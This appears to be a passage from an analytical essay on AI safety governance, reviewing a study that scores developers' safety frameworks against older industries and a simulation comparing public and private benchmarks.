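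The difference between governance and risk analysis supports the idea that some markers are easier to borrow than others. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and board committees for decades, so a developer could appoint them now. Stelling and colleagues suggest that low governance scores may reflect a failure to adopt known practices, whereas risk analysis may need methods that don't exist yet.

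Most of the frameworks define how the developer decides whether to release a model, and ten of the twelve developers scored at least 50% on that criterion. But all twelve scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. A framework can therefore specify who makes the decision without specifying what result would stop a release. All twelve also scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

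Some commitments became vaguer between versions. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as, for example, doubling the pace of 2020–2024, which a tester could at least try to check. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". SB 53 may encourage such changes, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

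One objection to the study is that its criteria are already based on the analogy they appear to test, between AI and older industries. If AI needs different safety practices from aviation, a low score shows only that a framework differs from aviation's. Stelling and colleagues partly accept this, calling the criteria an "aspirational benchmark" and saying that AI may need approaches that nobody has developed. They also note that older industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, which may be unacceptable for the worst AI risks.

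The objection is stronger for some criteria than for others. Aviation regulators don't assign failure probabilities to software, so it would be odd to fault an AI developer for not giving one for its model. But a risk tolerance stated in words, such as a scenario the company won't allow, would meet the study's criteria as long as an outsider could check it. Letting outside evaluators publish without interference is a good idea whether or not language models are comparable to aircraft.

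The scores have other weaknesses. They rate developers' written frameworks rather than their conduct. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised in its framework. A developer could also earn credit for a threshold that was far too high. The researchers' organization, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score.

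### What disclosure, audits and incident reports are meant to fix

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, also compare AI evaluation with clinical trials and aviation, but they focus less on whether an individual test is accurate than on how people respond once its results matter. Developers train for the benchmark, and customers and investors direct their money to whoever scores highest. The paper argues that mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting help keep information reliable in aviation and medicine, where private incentives alone would not.

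They built a simulation with six developers, 51 groups of customers, investors, a regulator and the media. In some versions, language models made decisions for the organizations. The researchers compared public benchmarks with ones whose questions and scoring weights the evaluator kept private, and measured the gap between a model's score and how well it satisfied the customers who needed the tested skills.

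Keeping benchmarks private narrowed the gap between a model's score and its value to customers in most cases, but widened it in a few. As a simplified example, suppose a model scores 90 on coding and 50 on communication, and customers value both equally, so its value to them is 70. A public benchmark that gives coding 80% of the weight would score the model 82. If the private version gives coding 60%, the score falls to 74 and the gap narrows. If it gives coding 90%, the score rises to 86 and the gap widens, even without any cheating.

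The simulation is a useful warning that secrecy doesn't correct a badly chosen measure. It doesn't test the comparison with aviation and medicine, because the researchers varied the benchmark's design, not whether developers faced audits or had to disclose their results. They built some of the mismatch between benchmarks and customers into the simulation and present its results as hypotheses.
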